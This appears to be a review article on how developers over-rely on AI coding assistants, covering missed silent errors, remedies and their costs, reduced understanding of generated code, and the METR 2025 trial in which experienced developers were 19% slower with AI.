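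A visible failure might restore some caution, but the evidence for this is weak. People fixed about 39% of silent mistakes that came before a visible failure, 12 of 24 (50%) that came straight after one, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that vigilance may fade after a single success, but fading alone should have returned the rate to about 39%, not lowered it to 9%. The 11 cases came from only six people, so chance may have played a large part.

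Passing tests give people a reason to stop checking. One participant in the Python experiment said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, one person fixed an error message, wrote tests that checked whether the program could sign a message, saw them pass and submitted insecure code. Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests.

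Spending more time on code helps only if the time goes into the right check. In the Python experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but the longer time includes the fixing. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that students who spent longer on code suggestions did better on questions that tested their attention, and that students who accepted more suggestions did worse. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, found that reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated but gave it the same scrutiny.

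### What developers say they do

Most developers say that they check. In the dependence survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, developers at every level of experience were commonly reluctant to skip human review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* found that 64.9% of survey respondents initially trusted a pull request less if an AI had written it, while 10.9% trusted it more. Experience made no significant difference to this initial trust.

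These answers are compatible with the high miss rates. The dependence survey asked whether people would be comfortable skipping review, and someone who truthfully says no can still review badly, as most participants in the Python experiment did. Respondents may also remember their habits as better than they were or give the answer that sounds professional. The researchers recruited mainly through a paid online panel and aimed to collect a range of experiences, not to estimate how common each one was.

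There is also some direct evidence that people check code as they say they do. In the experiment by Saghi and colleagues, 16 students had Copilot write the code, and 11 of them then examined it by hand to see whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

Self-reports can help compare one person's work on different tasks. Sixteen people in the Python experiment fixed one silent mistake and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task they got right. Their confidence was a much poorer indicator of which task they had got right. A developer deciding whether to look again might do better to ask whether they checked the code as carefully as usual than whether they are sure it works.

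### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy for over-reliance is useful only if it helps developers tell right code from wrong code, or improves the code itself. Developers can easily accept less wrong code by rejecting more suggestions overall, but they then accept less right code too. For example, a developer who gets 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones, and rejects half of each at random, halves over-reliance but also rejects 40 right suggestions.

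Detailed specifications may make developers less likely to accept wrong code but more likely to doubt correct code. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the code performed better when developers spelled out every constraint and edge case. The developers also became more cautious, and their confidence fell about 20 points short of the code's actual performance. Writing everything down also takes time, though developers can use the list of edge cases as a list of things to test.

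Explanations have not reliably reduced over-reliance. In Kaufman and Murali's assertion experiment, they made no overall difference to accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on AI-assisted decisions in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A developer can test the explanation "a charge of $20 and a refund of $20 leave a balance of zero" by running the code with those values, whereas "this function correctly reconciles all charges" only repeats the claim that the code works.

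Asking people to commit to a view before they see the AI's answer has better support, though mostly from outside programming. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures of this type frustrating or cumbersome. For code, a developer could write down the expected output for two or three awkward inputs before reading the agent's work. Correct code would pass these checks and wrong code might fail, so they should help the developer reject wrong code without also rejecting correct code. A vague idea of how the code should look could instead lead the developer to reject a good solution that looks different.

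Showing developers the tests before the code is similar, except that the assistant writes the tests. People in the assertion experiment accepted half of the wrong assertions, so developers may also approve a wrong test and then trust the code that passes it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) also warns that tests don't always reduce the work of checking.

Another option is to highlight the parts of the code that are most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) cites a study of handwriting recognition in which highlighting errors slowed people down and reduced the error rate. With code, it is hard to decide what to highlight, because a model's probability for a word measures how expected the word was, not whether it is right. Highlighting also can't mark a missing line, such as the check of the server's name.

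In the Python experiment, people fixed 28% of silent mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how well their first three solutions did. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better targeted. The improvement is one of the largest effects in this research, but practice could explain some of it because everyone received the feedback. In ordinary work, the equivalent would be telling developers which of their accepted changes later caused bugs.

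Some remedies aim to improve the code rather than the developer's judgement. After the Copilot security experiment, researchers returned to 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to review its code against security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing server-name checks, but none of three common omissions in the harder task. One extra prompt takes little effort, so this seems worth doing, provided the developer reruns the tests afterwards in case the revision has broken something. The developer also has to act on the advice. One participant asked for a security review, received sensible advice and finished the task without following it.

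Automated reviewers, which comment on a change before a person reads it, had disappointing results in two 2024 studies. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a model's review to start from. Those who had one found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. They concentrated on the places the model had flagged and searched less elsewhere. *Automated Code Review In Practice* found that pull requests took longer to close after companies introduced an automated reviewer, perhaps because developers were fixing the problems it found. Human reviewers didn't write significantly fewer comments.

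The tools have improved since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 identified, in its five most important comments on each change, 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because the original reviewers had missed those bugs. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and developers may not fix the bugs that the agent catches. If most of its five comments on each change are false alarms, they may start to ignore it.

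### When checking less makes sense

As models improve, it may be reasonable to check their code less. Suppose *p* is the chance that the code is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *L* the time saved by catching it now, and *c* the time the check takes. Leaving false alarms aside, the check pays for itself on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A five-minute check roughly breaks even if the model is wrong 10% of the time, the check catches 40% of mistakes (about the rate in the Python experiment), and each missed mistake wastes two hours. The check saves 0.10 × 0.40 × 120, or 4.8 minutes, on average. With a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check saves about one minute and isn't worth doing.

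That conclusion can reverse when mistakes are more serious. If the code handles payments and a mistake would take 50 hours to fix, the check saves 24 minutes on average even with the better model. The check's value also depends on how many mistakes it catches. A test designed around the riskiest requirement might catch 80% of them, which would double the check's value, while rereading the code without a plan might catch very few. It would therefore make sense to drop general checks on low-stakes code first and keep specific ones where mistakes are serious.

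Some evidence suggests that error rates are now low enough for this to matter. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested programs with random input and found that those written by AI agents failed less often than human-written versions from standard software repositories. Random input is good at exposing crashes, but it wouldn't reveal a program that runs normally while ignoring refunds.

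*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and humans and mostly found no significant difference in how often they introduced bugs. But it covered only merged pull requests, most of which had presumably passed a review. The result suggests that agents' code can be about as reliable as humans' code after the usual review, so it gives little support for skipping that review.

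A developer who wants to use the formula also needs to know *p* for their own work, and experience gives a biased estimate of it. The developer who caught four of ten mistakes would estimate the error rate at 4% and the value of a check at 1.9 minutes, when a check is really worth 4.8 minutes. Checking a small random sample of accepted code very thoroughly would give a better estimate, and would take much less time than checking all of it as thoroughly.

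## How well developers understand the code they accepted

Code that works when a developer accepts it can still cause trouble later, when requirements change or a bug turns up in a case nobody tested. If the assistant can't deal with the problem, the developer has to understand the code well enough to do so. Developers who wrote the code by hand learned how it works along the way, but those who accepted it may have to learn this now, so reading it takes up some of the time saved in writing. Quality can suffer too, because a developer who misreads the code is more likely to miss a bug or introduce one.

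Cognitive debt is the gap between what developers understand of their code and what they need to understand to work on it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces the metaphor to 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to going into debt. Researchers also use the term for two other problems, a team's loss of knowledge about its system and a decline in people's thinking skills.

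The maintenance trial by Borg and colleagues didn't measure this debt, because the developers who extended the code were all new to it.

### Hunting for bugs in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues had 35 students, academic staff and professional developers produce code in Java and then search it for bugs. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant did one task by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. In this crossover design, each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill distort the result less than they would with separate groups.

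Participants had to revise their code until it passed the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four small bugs in each of the two solutions, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They hadn't told participants that they would be asked to find bugs, so nobody had a reason to study their code in advance.

| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
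|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per bug found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of found bugs that people said they spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants searched self-written code 20% faster than generated code and found 11% more of the bugs. The researchers tested these two differences only in combination, as seconds per bug, adjusted for the task, the order and participants' skill. Participants spent an estimated 22% less time per bug in self-written code (95% interval 1% to 38%), a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer (p < 0.001), so prompting for code and getting it to work teaches people something about it.

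The gap may be partly due to memory, because people had spent longer with the code they wrote by hand and searched it during the same session. After a few months they would have forgotten much of it, and the gap might be smaller.

Programming took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average without the model and 14 minutes 31 seconds with it. After the same kind of adjustment, programming took 91% longer without the model (p < 0.001). Participants didn't use the time they saved to do extra checks. They ran the tests about as often in both conditions, and ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

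The researchers used a small model, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B, which they ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, its first answer was wrong in all ten attempts. A stronger model would probably have saved more time, though its effect on understanding is harder to predict. Five participants said that their own mistakes during programming had taught them where to look for bugs, and a better model leaves fewer mistakes to learn from. But its code might be closer to what a developer expects, and therefore easier to follow.

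People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood their code worst. The researchers measured reliance by the share of the final code that came from the model, and low engagement by how much of the task description people copied into their prompts. People who scored high on both took especially long to find each bug (p = 0.002 for the combination). The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and weaker programmers may copy more, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis for further experiments.

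Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 rated their understanding of both solutions equally and 12 rated the self-written one higher. Higher ratings were associated with faster searches, so developers seem to have some idea of how well they understand their code.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Developers also need to understand the tools their code is built on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers still learn a new tool when an assistant can do the work. The 52 participants worked on two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could produce the full solution, and everyone could search the web. After at most 35 minutes, all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI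 company where Tamkin works, the participants knew about the quiz in advance but were told to work as quickly as possible.

Developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.010). Anthropic's summary gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. Developers with the assistant finished in around 23 minutes, about two minutes sooner than those without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.391).

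The experiment probably underestimated the time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task and their times were cut off at the limit. Everyone with AI finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the saving was significant, but partly because those without AI struggled with ordinary Python. The researchers added Python hints for the main experiment.

The quiz gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median developer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned from resolving errors themselves, which fits what Oertel's participants said about their own mistakes.

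The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped most of the AI users by how they worked.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
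| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who kept asking the assistant to debug took longer than any other group and learned the least. This doesn't show that re-prompting caused their low scores, because someone who doesn't understand the library will also have more bugs to report. Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change a group's average considerably.

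The two people with the highest scores worked almost like those who had the assistant write everything, except that they then asked questions about the result. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

### Questions about code people had just produced

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, tested how well participants understood their own programs. A quiz about a library measures learning instead, and a developer could do badly on it while knowing their own program well. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, and had up to 75 minutes per task. An OpenAI model then wrote questions about each person's code, such as where it computed the total duration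 of each game. Participants could look at their code while they answered, but couldn't use AI or the web.

The median solution scored higher for completeness with AI than without it (84 versus 35 out of 100), but the median share of correct answers was lower (87.5% versus 100%). After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 11, p = 0.016). People also seemed to take longer to answer with AI, but this difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at the first session, which an earlier task couldn't have affected.

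The loss of understanding was largest on the task where AI helped most. Twelve master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, some with AI and some without. Median completeness was 100 with AI and 42.5 without, but those with AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those without. The groups were tiny, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

People who used AI had more working code to explain, so someone who can explain 87.5% of a nearly complete program may understand more code in total than someone who can explain every line of a program that is a third finished. That is a benefit, but it doesn't help when the bug is in the part they can't explain.

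Balepur and colleagues had students build a game with either a coding agent or a chatbot limited to syntax help, and found a larger loss. The students couldn't look back at the full program while they answered questions.

| Type of question | Correct, agent | Correct, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
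| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between two snippets would be right 50% of the time, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. This hardly matters for some work, since a developer can open the file. Their failure to explain what a snippet was for is more serious, because the snippet was on the screen. The agent users predicted the effects of a change as well as the others did, though the researchers suspect that those questions were too easy.

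The researchers used a statistical model to analyze the later extension task. The agent's better starting code was associated with students meeting 18 percentage points more of the new requirements, but their weaker understanding was associated with meeting 20 points fewer, so the two roughly cancelled out.

### Why two experiments found no clear loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With Copilot, they finished the first part in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. On questions about the application, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

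In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students added user registration to a web shop using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. They then all added a login feature without help. Average comprehension was similar with and without AI, but individuals varied widely. Some planned and understood their changes, while others understood the plan but needed ChatGPT to carry it out. Another group did well with ChatGPT but understood little and struggled without it. The researchers derived these types from the same 21 students, so the types don't explain why the students differed.

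Neither result is good evidence against a loss of understanding. A trial with 21 people in two groups has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. In the Copilot experiment, everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. That familiarity could have hidden a loss.

The experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about the existing application, such as which files a developer would have to change to add a new error message. Students had to find their way around that application whether or not they used Copilot. Balepur and colleagues asked about code the agent had written, which its users might never have read. An assistant may do little harm to developers' knowledge of the existing application while greatly reducing their knowledge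 of the new code.

It probably also matters whether people can see the code while answering questions. The loss was about 6 points when they could look at their program and up to 37 points when they couldn't. The experiments differed in other ways, but the pattern makes sense because people who can reread the code can make up for much of what they didn't learn while producing it. Rereading takes extra time, which a comprehension score doesn't measure.

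### Habits that go with better understanding

Several experiments link understanding to working directly with the code. In the Copilot condition, the students who scored higher switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as the others. They spent 8% of their time looking at Copilot's answers, compared with 24% for the lower scorers. In the agent experiment, students who accepted changes file by file scored 78% on average, while those who accepted them implicitly by sending the next prompt scored 62%. The file-by-file group already knew more about web development, which explains some of the difference.

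The evidence on asking for explanations is less consistent. Asking for them was associated with high scores in the Trio experiment, but the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code averaged only 64%. The researchers' example is a request to explain the whole project, which may teach less than a specific question about a line the developer has just read. Repeated debugging with the agent wasn't especially harmful, as the five students who did it scored 69%, near the middle.

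None of these experiments randomly assigned developers to different habits. A developer who reads each change before accepting it will probably understand the code better, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### When a later repair uses up the saving

In the study by Oertel and colleagues, using the model saved 10 minutes 10 seconds of programming per task, but finding one bug took 9 seconds longer in generated code than in self-written code. At that rate, a developer would have to find about 67 bugs in a task before weaker understanding of the code cancelled the time saved.

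Real repairs can take much longer than a hunt through one short piece of code. Assume that the ratio between the search times stays the same in larger programs. Generated code then takes 41.6 ÷ 32.5, or 1.28 times, as long to repair. If the repair would take *M* minutes in self-written code, it takes an extra 0.28 × *M* minutes in generated code, and the saving is gone when

0.28 × *M* = 10.2

which gives an *M* of about 36 minutes. A single repair that takes 46 minutes instead of 36 uses up everything the model saved.

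A developer who accepted code without reading it may know it no better than code they have never seen. The ratio is then 87.2 ÷ 32.5, or 2.68, and a repair that would have taken only 6 minutes in self-written code uses up the saving. If the repair comes so late that the developer would have forgotten self-written code too, the ratio approaches 1 and the saving remains.

The 36-minute break-even point is a very rough estimate, because the 95% interval for the difference between self-written and generated code gives break-even points from about 17 minutes to many hours.

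Developers may lose more time to missed bugs than to slow searches. Participants missed 11.5% of the bugs in self-written code and 20% in generated code. If each missed bug eventually takes up 120 minutes, as in the earlier examples, the difference of 8.5 percentage points adds an average of 0.085 × 120, or 10.2 minutes, for each bug the developer has to look for. One bug is then enough to cancel the average time saved, even if the search takes no longer.

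However, most code won't need a difficult repair. If one task in five leads to a single bug of this kind, the average loss is 2 minutes and the developer still saves 8. It would be a mistake to spend ten minutes studying every generated function to avoid a 2-minute loss. As with checking, the extra time is worthwhile for code where a missed bug would do far more harm.

The calculation also assumes that the developer makes the repair by hand. If an assistant can find and fix the bug, the developer doesn't have to understand the code, and this should happen more often as models improve. One student in the agent experiment asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you". The answer depends on how often the assistant gets stuck. Six of Oertel's participants described repeatedly feeding error messages back to a model without getting a working solution or a better understanding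 of the problem. The developer then still has to read the code, and has also lost the time spent prompting.

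## The METR trial of 2025: experienced developers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Most laboratory experiments instead give people unfamiliar code and a task they can finish in one sitting. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

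### Real tasks assigned by chance

The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average participant had already made 1,500 commits to their project. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split larger jobs into tasks of up to two hours where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to one of the two conditions. One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library, whose code for splitting text into sentences turned "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, one for each exclamation mark. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. METR assigned the task to the condition without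 AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Defining the tasks first kept developers from appearing more productive with AI just by splitting one change into three pull requests. They could still vary how much work they did within a task.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could use search engines but not generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted each change as a pull request, made any corrections the reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had actively worked before and after the review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

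### Why the raw difference was 34%

The average task took 34% longer with AI allowed, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Before the draw, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks in the other group. A gap that size can easily arise by luck (p = 0.28), but it still distorts the comparison. The researchers corrected for it with this equation:

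log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The term with *F* accounts for difficulty, so β measures the difference with AI among tasks that developers expected to be equally long. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 is a 19% increase. Adjusting for *F* doesn't bias the result, because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

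The difference in difficulty accounts for most of the drop from 34% to 19%. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, or 22% more time. The remaining few points probably come mainly from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks.

The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, according to METR (2026). The data therefore fit a trivial slowdown about as well as a severe one. A method that also allows for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the original interval starts at only 2%, the evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is only moderately strong, though there is much stronger evidence that it didn't save them a quarter of their time.

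### What everyone expected

Almost everyone expected AI to save time. The researchers told 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts how the trial worked, asked them to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer.

| | Time change | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 min |
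| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 min |

Individual forecasters mostly agreed with the averages that AI would save time. In the full forecasts that METR published, at least three-quarters of the economists predicted a saving of 26% or more. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, and the most pessimistic of them predicted no effect.

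The developers' estimate afterwards is more surprising, because they had just done the work. But nobody did the same task twice, so they had to compare the time they spent with the time they imagined a task would have taken without AI. They also gave only one estimate for the whole trial in a survey at the end, and it was close to what they had expected at the start.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, noted that developers slightly overestimated how long tasks would take without AI. This may have contributed to their belief that AI had saved them time. A developer who thinks a 40-minute job would have taken an hour by hand will believe AI saved time if the job takes 50 minutes with it. However, to mistake 119 minutes for a 20% saving, a developer would have to believe that a 100-minute job would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, so a slight overestimate explains only a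 small part of the error.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, concluded that even expert developers aren't great at predicting how long tasks will take. But they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't (1 would be a perfect correlation).

The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more, and it slowed them down most where they had forecast the least benefit. They overestimated AI whether they forecast a large benefit or a small one, but a developer who used it only for the most promising tasks might have avoided most of the slowdown.

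### Where the time went

The researchers had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, cases of cheating and recordings that didn't match the reported times, they had 84 hours from 74 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time on writing code and on reading or searching for information. They spent more of their time writing prompts, waiting for the assistant and reviewing its output, and were idle for a somewhat larger share.

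Developers spent about 9% of their time on tasks with AI reviewing and cleaning up the assistant's output, and about 4% waiting for it. On a 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes and 5 minutes. Together these come close to the 19 extra minutes, but they don't fully explain the slowdown, because AI also reduced other work. The shares are approximate because the labellers started with the shorter recordings.

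The 4% may understate the time lost to waiting. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, while another spent the waits on Twitter. A developer who opens Twitter while the assistant works and stays there after it finishes has lost time because of the wait, but at least some of that time would be labeled as unrelated activity.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's outputs in Cursor. When they didn't accept one, they tried a different prompt or gave up and undid the changes. All of the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

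One participant maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He found the agent surprisingly bad at matching the style of the existing code, even when there were many examples in neighbouring folders. When he needed a lot of similar tests, he improved his prompt until the agent produced three or four in a row that needed no changes. Then it started making mistakes again, and he had to start a new session and paste the prompt back in. Writing the tests took 4 hours 20 minutes, although he had estimated one hour. He had more fun making a game of getting the agent to do everything than he would have had typing repetitive code, but he doubts it was faster.

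His overrun alone isn't evidence of a slowdown, since he overestimated some tasks and underestimated others, both with and without AI. For example, a job without AI took him 90 minutes instead of the 60 he had estimated.

### Five likely causes

The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and judged that five probably contributed to the slowdown. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any of them separately.

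The developers' over-optimism may explain why they kept using AI. They were free to stop, so if they had cared only about speed and judged the tools correctly, allowing AI should not have slowed them down. On average it did, which suggests that they misjudged the tools, had other reasons to use them, or were still learning.

The assistant had less to contribute when developers were **familiar with the project**. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated themselves experienced in, and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. They described AI as much more useful when they didn't know what they were doing. One developer had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, and thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. Another used Cursor and found a helper function in his own project that he hadn't known existed.

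The **size and complexity of the projects** also seem to have caused trouble. One developer lost time finding and removing odd changes the assistant had made elsewhere in the code, and thought it had introduced as many errors as it fixed. The acceptance figures show the fourth factor, the assistant's **low reliability**.

The last factor is **unwritten knowledge**. One developer knew that a certain line had to stay so that the code would still work with older data or programs in an unusual case. The model didn't have this information, and the developer found such details very hard to put into a prompt. The Microsoft developers observed by Kumar and colleagues had the same problem.

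Several of these causes can occur together. An old, large project relies on more unwritten knowledge, which makes the assistant less reliable, and the maintainer's familiarity with the code makes working by hand faster. The researchers therefore say their results are consistent with the assistant saving a lot of time on a small new project, or for a developer who is new to the code.

### Overuse, ease and extra work

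The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other factors. The most relevant here is that the experiment itself may have encouraged developers to overuse AI. The instructions left the choice to them, but several said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. The researchers found no clear difference in the slowdown between developers who said they used AI normally and those who said they were experimenting or using it as much as possible, but the groups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

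Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that AI made tasks feel like less effort, although one noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Giving up some speed for comfort is reasonable, and it isn't over-reliance if the developer knows the work is slower. But on average these developers thought they had become faster, so most of them can't have been making that trade knowingly.

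Developers may have spent some of the extra time doing extra work. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more code relative to how long the task was forecast to take, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better or more complete. One developer made tedious improvements that he might have skipped without AI. However, developers who reported that their tasks had grown with AI were slowed down less than the others, whereas we would expect them to be slowed down more if the growth explained the slowdown.

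The finished code doesn't seem to have been worse with AI. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections with AI and 9 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also saw no obvious difference in the quality of the pull requests.

### Time spent on discarded attempts

The trial gives little reason to think that accepting bad code slowed these developers. They rejected most of what the assistant wrote, 75% said they read every line of the code they used, and other maintainers typically reviewed the result. They more likely over-relied on the assistant by continuing to prompt when working by hand would have been quicker. One developer said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid everything and wrote the code himself.

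Familiarity with the code makes this mistake easier to make, because an expert has less time to save. The earlier calculation for one more prompt shows this when it includes cleanup. Suppose an attempt takes 5 minutes and succeeds 44% of the time, and a success needs another 5 minutes of cleanup. If a newcomer would take 30 minutes to do the job by hand, trying AI first takes 5 + 0.44 × 5 + 0.56 × 30, or 24 minutes on average, which saves 6 minutes. If a maintainer would take 10 minutes by hand, trying AI first takes 12.8 minutes on average, which adds nearly 3.

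This explanation fits the trial's results, but they don't prove it. The researchers randomised whether developers could use AI, not how long they persisted with it. They also didn't publish the total time spent on attempts that developers threw away. The 44% refers to single outputs, and one task might need several. A rejected output may also have been useful if it gave the developer an idea.

One participant compared prompting to repeatedly pressing a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything. If each press takes a minute, pressing the button saves time on average only when the job would take more than 100 minutes by hand.

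Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but some were faster. According to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, one of them, Quentin Anthony, had a 38% speedup, the largest in the trial. Individual results like this are very imprecise because each developer did only about 15 tasks.

### Would more practice have helped?

The most common objection is that the developers didn't know the tools well enough, since 56% of them had never used Cursor. In a blog post about *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmer Simon Willison argued that AI tools are harder to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning them. Mowshowitz also considered lack of experience by far the strongest counterargument.

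Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that participants in some earlier studies had similar or less experience and still became faster with AI. More than 90% of METR's developers had used language models before, and most already used VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is based. He also said that developers with a lot of AI experience might have become worse at working without it. The measured benefit would then be larger even if they were no faster with AI than before.

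The trial's data give the objection little support, at least for the early part of the learning curve. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference, and the slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor. A statistical adviser to METR added in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end.

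Critics often cite the one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and who was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer corrected his earlier answer and said he had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down. Including both developers changes the estimate for experienced Cursor users from about 25% faster to roughly no effect. Two people are too few to settle the question, and Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

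### Sample size, pay and self-reported time

Sixteen developers are too few to represent the profession, and they weren't a random sample of it. The small number is less of a problem for comparing the two conditions, because each developer worked in both. Recht considered METR's analysis no better or worse than other quantitative social science, but wanted to see the raw times so that others could check it. METR has since released the full dataset.

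Some commenters objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. METR replied that a bonus for each finished task could have tempted developers to split tasks up or lower their standards. The pay was also the same in both conditions, so it would explain the result only if it led developers to waste more time with AI than without it. That is possible, for example if they felt less guilty about letting an agent run than about typing slowly, but there is no direct evidence for it.

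The developers' reports of their time are credible even though they badly misjudged AI's effect, because noting how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken some other way. The researchers also checked the reports against the recordings and found that, on the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by the reports and 25% by the recordings.

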